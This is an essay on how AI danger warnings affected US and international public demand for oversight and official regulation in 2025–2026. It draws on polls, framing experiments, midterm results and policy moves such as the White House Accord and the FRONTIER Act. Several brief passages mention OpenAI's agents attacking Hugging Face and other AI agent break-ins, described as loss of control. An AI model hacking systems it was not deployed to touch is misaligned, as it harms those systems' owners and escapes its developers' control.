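Quinnipiac's figure barely changed between March and September, even though the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation happened in between. People may have thought neither event had much to do with their daily lives.

Navigator's two questions come closest to measuring demand for oversight, and both show it rising. Support for regulation rose 6 points, which is probably a real increase, since two polls of about 1,000 people each would rarely differ by more than about 4 points by chance. The share naming AI as a top priority tripled, rising 4 points in the eight months to August and then 5 points in each of the next two months, when the warnings were most intense.

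Americans therefore seem to have wanted government action on AI more in October 2026 than in December 2025, though they did not expect much more harm from AI. Nearly the reverse happened with terrorism, where belief in the danger held steady for years while its salience fell.

### How wording changes the answer

Two Ipsos polls taken within a few weeks of each other produced very different figures for hostility to AI. In September, 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In October, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, with hardly anyone declining to choose a side, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Public opinion had probably not changed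 sharply in either direction between the polls.

Questions about extinction are even more sensitive to wording. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of Americans in April 2025 worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A month later, only 33% in the ABC poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction. All three polls could accurately describe the same unchanging public, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a danger without thinking the risk is high. The apparent surge in alarm in September and collapse in October, which the habituation account predicts, may therefore reflect only the wording of the questions.

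Support for some kind of oversight is high however the question is worded, though the level varies. Eichen and colleagues found that 58% wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77% of voters in May considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That question at least mentions a drawback, though respondents did not have to bear it themselves.

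Most people still choose caution when pollsters offer the race with China or the rest of the world as the alternative, though officials in Washington find the race argument far more persuasive than the public does. In December 2025, Fox News found that about 8 in 10 voters preferred developing AI carefully over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries.

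CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

### Whom people trust to do the checking

Many Americans want AI regulated but doubt the people who would regulate it. About 63% of voters told Fox News in January 2026 that they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, few people thought either party was better at handling AI (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

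Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. An earlier Fox News poll, in December 2025, asked who should oversee AI but didn't include independent experts as an option. The answers split almost evenly between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Much of the apparent support for industry self-regulation in that poll may have come from people who would have preferred independent experts.

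These answers suggest that the public cares whether a monitor is independent, but they don't show whether people would keep watching independent experts once those experts were at work. None of the repeated questions asks who should oversee the experts, although the claim about vigilance depends most on that. The January figure is the nearest substitute. Long-standing distrust of federal regulators could make people insist on checks or give up on regulation as pointless.

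Researchers disagree about how trust in government affects support for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more, and people who saw AI as riskier, were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. If the same pattern holds over time, falling trust in government could reduce support for regulation even as fear of AI rises.

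### Beyond the United States

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People in all seven countries agreed strongly that AI requires regulation. Unlike Bullock and colleagues, they found no clear link between this view and trust in government. The difference could come from the countries, the years or the questions, since supporting a ban is a much stronger position than agreeing that AI needs rules.

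The survey also included an experiment in which participants chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, made either government or companies the regulator, and set either national or international rules. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Participants chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was clear in every country except China, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

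Opinions about who should regulate AI varied much more. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government control to company control, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents in most countries favoured international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans were undecided.

People in the survey who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. If exposure to warnings wore down vigilance, the most exposed people should lose interest first. People who know more about AI have probably heard more warnings, though knowledge is only a rough proxy for exposure. Since the survey took place only once, the result could also mean that people who already wanted regulation read more about AI.

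The British evidence comes from a single poll, which Opinium conducted for the radio station LBC in September 2026. It found that 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. It also found that 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted to stop it altogether. These figures are close to the American ones, and British people had heard much the same warnings from the same American companies.

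### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics of the extinction warnings think that stories about a distant catastrophe distract the public from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits the companies responsible. If this "distraction hypothesis" is right, warnings could weaken demand for oversight of current AI even as people become more afraid of future systems.

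Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis with 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read no headlines. To keep the writing style consistent, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

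In the first study, participants then rated whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each harm. Hoes and Gilardi later worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second study and asked all three questions in the third. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

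| Rating | Study 1, February | Study 2, May | Study 3, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

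The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance alone, so the researchers based the labels on a stricter standard.

The extinction headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1, ratings of immediate harm also rose, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. People in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

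The result for impact in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction. People who read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect was 5.1%, just above the threshold. Study 3 was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction. A simple average of the two results is about −0.16 points, a very slight shift. But half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so Study 3 doesn't rule out an effect in Britain.

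Hoes and Gilardi are right that their results do not consistently support the distraction hypothesis, but the results are more informative about belief than about demand for oversight. The researchers also asked whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, whether they supported policies to govern AI. These outcomes are much closer to step 7, but in the main article they report effects only for capability, likelihood and impact. The data are public, so other researchers could test whether reading about extinction made people more willing to sign.

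Later polls are consistent with the experiments. In September 2026, after weeks of news about extinction, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In the ABC poll in October, far more people saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or lost jobs (65%) than of extinction.

The experiments cannot show what years of warnings do. Participants read five short headlines and answered questions straight away, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. The control group had also lived through the pause letter and the extinction statement, so comparing it with the other groups shows only what five more headlines add to a year of coverage. Everyone in the extinction group read the same number of headlines, so the experiments also can't show whether the fifth had less effect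 than the first.

Repeating the experiment on new people every year would help show whether the warnings lose force. If extinction headlines raised the capability rating by 0.28 points in 2024 but only 0.05 in 2028, that would suggest they had. The effect was nearly the same in February and June 2024, but four months is far too short to test the claim about persistent threat framing.

### Belief without much action

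People can tell a pollster they want more AI regulation without considering AI a priority, so asking them to rank it against other problems is a harder test of their concern. In Navigator's October 2026 poll, only about a fifth of Americans put AI among their top five, about the same share as chose crime or taxes. About twice as many chose healthcare (41%) or jobs and the economy (44%), and 61% chose inflation and living costs. Two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation, so at least two-thirds of that group did not put AI in their top five.

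Protests have been small, including the London march in February. One of the best-known protests of 2025 was one man's hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, expects self-driving trucks to take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said. He was paying attention and worried but saw no way to act, so his inaction looks more like resignation than habituation.

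Almost one in four Britons told Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, as did about a third of 18- to 34-year-olds. Most had cut back rather than stopped. People often report their own behaviour inaccurately, especially soon after alarming news, so company records of use would be better evidence. Giving up a chatbot also does not increase oversight of the company that makes it.

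People can keep using AI and still worry about its dangers. In the second half of 2025, the share of American voters using it at least monthly rose 6 points to 48%, and worry rose too. In the ABC poll, half of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, though most thought it was bad for society. Someone can reasonably find a product useful and still want the government to regulate it, as most people do with cars. In Navigator's October poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, only slightly below the share of the whole population.

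Worry and demand for oversight differ most among young adults. In the two years to December 2025, strong worry about AI rose by 13 points among voters under 30, more than among voters in general. But in May 2026, 69% of them thought it urgent for the government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of voters aged 65 and over. This is roughly the pattern that would appear if the people who encounter AI and warnings about it most often were losing interest in oversight. Still, 69% is a large majority, and each poll included few young voters. They may also have been less eager for regulation from the start.

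### AI in the 2026 midterms

The elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether Americans would vote on their concerns about AI. In exit polls, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a major factor (Bolt, 2026, *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning*). More voters said the same of corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war with Iran (74%) and immigration (73%). Because the question combined AI with data centres, the answers cannot show which of the two voters had in mind.

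Most of the campaigning was about data centres. The examples in PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) include Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held. ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, cites a Politico investigation which found that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. According to ynet, AI safety campaigners succeeded by translating an abstract fear of extinction into everyday problems such as lost jobs, children's safety online and noisy data centres near people's homes.

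Votes to limit data centres were mainly about local harm, judging by the reasons people gave. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans in August 2026 and found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of water and power. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. By its count, voters then approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres. Giella reported 46 of 47, and the counts differ partly because people disagree about which measures to include.

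It is also unclear how many votes AI changed. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and other characteristics. But voters can adopt a position because their preferred candidate holds it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre nearby, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Another exit-poll analysis by CBS News (2026) attributes the Democratic victory mainly to the economy and disapproval of President Trump.

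Some candidates did campaign for oversight of AI developers. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) describes spending by two rival groups. Public First, which supports stricter regulation and received money from Anthropic, says it spent more than $63 million. Of the 17 congressional candidates it backed, 10 won. The winners included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written a major state law on AI. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants lighter rules. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

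These totals are weak evidence of what voters wanted. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. The groups opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote that state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, more than the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him. That vote came before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so it might have gone differently in the autumn.

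Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did raise extinction in his victory speech, accusing "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. He used the danger as a reason to be angry with rich people, giving the audience an enemy that extinction warnings usually lack. Similarly, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winning Democrats promising to protect Americans from "AI billionaires" and to subpoena technology executives.

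By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than help it, according to NBC's exit poll. Data centres and jobs seem to have mattered more to most of them than extinction did, but the warnings may still have had an effect. Reuters/Ipsos found in September that 69% of Americans had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Someone who already disliked a planned data centre may have found it easier to vote against it after hearing the companies that would use it call their own product dangerous.

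### Why rising demand could still fade

By late 2026, the public had heard prominent warnings about AI for more than three years, and demand for regulation had risen during the most recent year. This is evidence that the warnings had not yet worn down that demand, at least in the United States, but it doesn't show that the public will stay vigilant.

Public demand for oversight can rise even as each warning has less effect. If four warnings raised support for regulation by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 percentage points, support would rise by 7.5 points even though each warning had half the effect of the one before. Pollsters would need to measure support just before and after each of several similar warnings to detect such a decline. In Navigator's series, AI's salience rose as much between September and October as between August and September, but new incidents and an election campaign were also drawing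 attention to AI.

The other steps in the chain have also barely begun, since Anthropic's embedded evaluators started work only that autumn. A similar poll about terrorism in early 2002 would have shown strong support for new powers, without indicating that opinion would turn against them over the next decade.

A more demanding test will come if AI causes no major incident for a year or two. If support for regulation then falls while independent evaluators report that the systems are becoming more dangerous, people will probably have relaxed too soon. If it falls after new rules take effect, people may believe that the government has dealt with the problem. Pollsters could tell these explanations apart by asking people who no longer want more regulation why they changed their minds and whether they know who checks the AI companies now.

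## How talk of danger has strengthened and weakened official oversight of AI developers

Officials can weaken oversight of AI developers while the public wants more. By autumn 2026 most Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but on 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

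Some critics think talk of danger contributes to results like this. They blame the idea of a race with China, the secrecy that comes with national security, the authority that warnings give AI companies, or the attention that distant disasters draw away from present harm. If they are right, talk of danger could weaken oversight even if the public kept paying attention.

### Regulation as surrender

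*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that framing AI development as a race leads governments to give up safety rules in the hope of getting ahead of a rival state, a policy it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice".

Abiri finds this reasoning throughout American politics since 2022. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he argued that America would beat China through innovation, not by burdening developers with European-style regulations. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Once people accept this reasoning, supporters of safety rules seem to be helping China.

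The policy makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, if rules slow companies down substantially, and if getting ahead without rules makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country might permanently give up safety rules for an advantage that lasts less than two years.

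An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the advantage matters. Suppose two countries each decide whether to drop their safety rules. If only one does, it gains 2 points from moving faster and its rival loses 2. If both do, these effects cancel out. For each country that drops its rules, both countries also lose 1.5 points, because AI accidents and stolen models cross borders. The table shows the result for one country.

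| | Rival keeps its rules | Rival drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules | 0 | −3.5 |
| Drop the rules | +0.5 | −3 |

Each country does better by dropping its rules, whatever the other does, so both drop them and end up at −3, when both would have had 0 by keeping them. But if moving faster is worth only 1 point, a country that drops its rules alone ends up at −0.5 instead of 0. If its rival has already dropped its rules, the country still does better by keeping its own (−2.5) than by dropping them too (−3).

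Abiri in effect argues that the advantage is small. Critics can reply that even a few months' lead could matter if AI became decisive in cyberwarfare. The shrinking gap is weak evidence against them, because the data cover one short period and the gap could widen again.

The evidence on what rules cost is also poor. A technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. Much of Abiri's evidence that rules can help innovation comes from environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI.

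Officials who talk about an AI race don't always act as if losing it were their greatest fear. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws, partly on the grounds that America was racing its adversaries. That same month, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But lighter regulation and chip exports both suit large American technology companies, so rivalry may not fully explain either decision.

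The argument that the United States must win an AI race has also failed to persuade the Senate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters had defended as necessary to beat China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement that was in the draft. But the rules kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri acknowledges that the Chinese government makes policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its reasons from public statements and successive drafts.

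### Security, secrecy and missing safety limits

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, focus more on who decides how safe AI has to be. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed early methods of analysing nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and the public's representatives should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested limiting a person's risk of death to about 1 in 10,000 a year.

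Engineers turn limits like this into targets for particular systems. On one common scale, a safety system at the lowest level may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level up to 0.01%. The system's makers then prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use.

Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies have adopted the term without adopting the targets that go with it. A company might claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability of one. Outsiders can't check such a claim, and the company decides how much risk everyone else bears.

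They argue that threat framing makes this easier. The United States set limits on nuclear risk during an arms race with the Soviet Union, but people who want faster adoption of AI now cite a race with China, and speculative talk of extinction, as reasons to do without such limits. One of their examples is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate generative AI for military use. It ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and the Pentagon has published few details of how that unit tests systems. Companies keep secret how they build their models, and the military classifies how it uses them.

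Governments had never set a numerical limit for these models, so this is better evidence that limits are missing than that anyone has lowered them. Testing for one intended use might also miss some dangers. Nobody deployed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so a safety case covering only their intended work could have missed that risk. Khlaaf and West dismissed loss of control as speculative in 2025, which is harder to do after the attack. But they are right that companies should not decide how much risk the public accepts.

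In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Clayton used to run the agency that regulates American financial markets, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that he has suggested financial regulation as a model. An intelligence chief could also bring the kind of secrecy that once protected atomic officials from scrutiny, but so far Clayton's intelligence post is the only sign of this, and it could be a coincidence.

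### AI companies as the indispensable experts

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's approach. Cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, in Kayser-Bril's account, exaggerate future dangers, which makes present ones look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control their creations.

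His evidence is mainly about timing. Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had adopted.

Executives who never meant to pause would have behaved this way, but so would executives willing to stop only if their rivals did. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies probably noticed how well the story worked and took advantage of it, though he doesn't claim to have found a plan. He also writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months after her speech. But the Commission's main proposal to delay parts of the act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. The Commission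 justified the delay mostly by the burden on business.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) claims that the leading companies have used their role as safety experts to gain immunity from antitrust and privacy rules, but it offers no policy data to support this. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), plaintiffs have since filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development, so talking about safety has not protected the companies from being sued.

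The people giving the warnings have also disagreed about regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk, who also runs an AI company, supported it. Their disagreement is evidence against the idea that the warnings were a shared strategy for avoiding regulation.

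In September 2026 some industry leaders asked for federal regulation, but Trump ruled it out, so it was the government that insisted on self-regulation. Companies may have asked partly because a federal law could replace stricter state laws, as Google had wanted in 2025. A company also risks little by asking for regulation if it expects the president to refuse.

The Accord still gives the companies most of the control. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor and a supervisory committee of the board. Each company hires its own auditor, and the signatories will meet to set standards. Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but a regulator enforces the rules those auditors work under. Nothing the White House had released by early October gave the Super Intelligence Force any role in enforcing the Accord.

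CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said they would only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. If the auditors' reports stay private, the public will be unable to judge whether the promises made any difference.

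### Distant disasters and present harm

Kayser-Bril also argues that talk of extinction changed what governments mean by AI risk. He notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 discussed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. By late 2023, von der Leyen had mentioned extinction in her speech.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report similar criticism of SB 1047, which opponents said steered American debate towards speculative threats and away from immediate ones. Their own review of 81 academic papers on the subject found many bold but poorly supported claims. It did not measure how officials spent their time, so it can't show that anything dropped off their agenda.

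Experiments have not consistently found that extinction headlines distract the public from immediate harms. But an agency has a fixed number of staff, so it might still neglect immediate harms even while the public worries about both those and extinction. In February 2025, for example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. Security did displace present harms in this case, though the government did not give extinction as the reason.

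Other governments have dealt with both catastrophic risks and everyday harms. Biden's 2023 order, for example, also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, proposes that states deal with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that arrangement, a congressional hearing on extinction would take no time away from a state bill on fraud.

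### What officials did and the reasons they gave

If talk of danger weakens oversight, we would expect officials who cut oversight to sometimes mention the danger, or at least to make the cuts soon after warnings. The table lists the main laws, orders and promises from 2023 to 2026. "Danger" means harm from AI itself, "rivalry" means losing to another country or company, and "cost" includes burdens on innovation.

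| Date | What happened | Effect on oversight | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | Biden brokers safety commitments from AI companies | Voluntary | Danger |
| October 2023 | Biden orders developers to report on their most powerful models | Stronger | Danger |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Stronger | Danger and fundamental rights |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Weaker | Poor targeting and cost |
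| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Weaker | Rivalry and cost |
| September 2025 | California requires safety plans and incident reports | Stronger | Danger |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, with similar duties | Stronger | Danger |
| December 2025 | Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws | Weaker | Rivalry and cost |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes its pledge to pause | Weaker | Rivalry with other companies |
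| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI law with a milder one | Weaker | Cost |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a system for checking models before release | Voluntary | Danger, apparently from cyberattacks |
| July 2026 | The EU delays its rules for high-risk uses of AI | Weaker | Cost and unfinished technical standards |
| August 2026 | The EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | Stronger | The 2024 law had set the date |
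| September 2026 | Companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary | Danger |
| By October 2026 | Illinois requires safety audits | Stronger | Danger |

In the six cases where oversight was weakened, officials or companies cited cost in five and rivalry in three, and never cited the danger of AI as a main reason. They did cite danger as a main reason for five of the six measures that strengthened oversight and for all three voluntary ones. These cases are a selection of prominent events, and people don't always give their real reasons, but the pattern counts against the idea that warnings about AI directly persuade officials to relax.

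The record best supports the argument about race framing. When Trump revoked Biden's requirements, he called them "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. His administration has since tried to override state AI laws through the December order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The December order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

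That pressure may have mattered in Colorado, where the legislature rewrote the state's AI law after the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had sued over it, but before any court ruled. However, the governor had worried about the law's burden on companies since he signed it in 2024, so he might have wanted it rewritten anyway.

Anthropic's case involves rivalry with other companies rather than with a foreign enemy. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. That request fits the same reasoning, because a company loses less by slowing down if its rivals do too.

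In late July 2026 the EU delayed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028. Days later, on 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce rules on general-purpose models, including those it thinks could cause large-scale harm. The timing seems to be a coincidence rather than a case of distant dangers crowding out present ones. Legislators had set the 2 August date two years earlier, and the Commission justified the delay by the cost to business and the lack of technical standards.

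### How much oversight the warnings produced

Defenders of the warnings can argue that without them, there would be little oversight of the most powerful AI systems. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, mainly regulated particular uses of AI. During negotiations, legislators added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent scientist who warns that AI could cause human extinction, later chaired one of the groups that drew up the EU's code of practice for these models.

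California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but asked experts to advise on a replacement, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law by the same legislator, Scott Wiener. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law probably would not have been written without the earlier fear of catastrophe, since catastrophic risk is its subject.

This is probably the best explanation for most of the stronger rules in the table, but other causes contributed. ChatGPT became popular during the EU negotiations and would have made legislators consider general-purpose models even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Crowell & Moring partly attribute the wave of state laws to recent break-ins by AI agents. The break-ins can't explain the laws in California and New York, because both governors signed them before the attacks of 2026. They more plausibly influenced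 the Accord, in which companies promised to stop their models from hacking other systems, even though Trump had dismissed the wider warnings as a hoax.

Much of what the warnings produced also falls short of full oversight. Biden's successor was able to cancel his reporting rules on his first day in office. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its 2025 law. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

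### Oversight in the new Congress

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027, in the November 2026 elections. The Business Times opinion piece *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks* (2026) argues that the Democrats have a mandate for stronger oversight. It also notes that members of both parties introduced AI bills after the hacking incidents.

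The most developed bill is probably the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require independent audits and reports of AI incidents, and would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would therefore give an American official the power to make corrections on the grounds of danger.

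The original bill would also have taken power away from the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, under which federal law would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group criticised the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill they introduced in July would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

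After the election Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. For example, if Congress required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year, Illinois could keep its rule. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need as many as 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has only about two dozen members, too few to provide those votes.

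Rivalry with China could still lead to more monitoring of a different kind. Tighter controls on chip exports have support in both parties, and legislators want to attach the Chip Security Act, among other bills, to the annual defence bill. The act's location checks would show where chips go, but not whether American developers use them safely.

Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to examine whether AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI-powered surveillance tools. It is unclear who would investigate. The incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some Democrats who expect to lead existing committees oppose one because they want to keep the subject for themselves.
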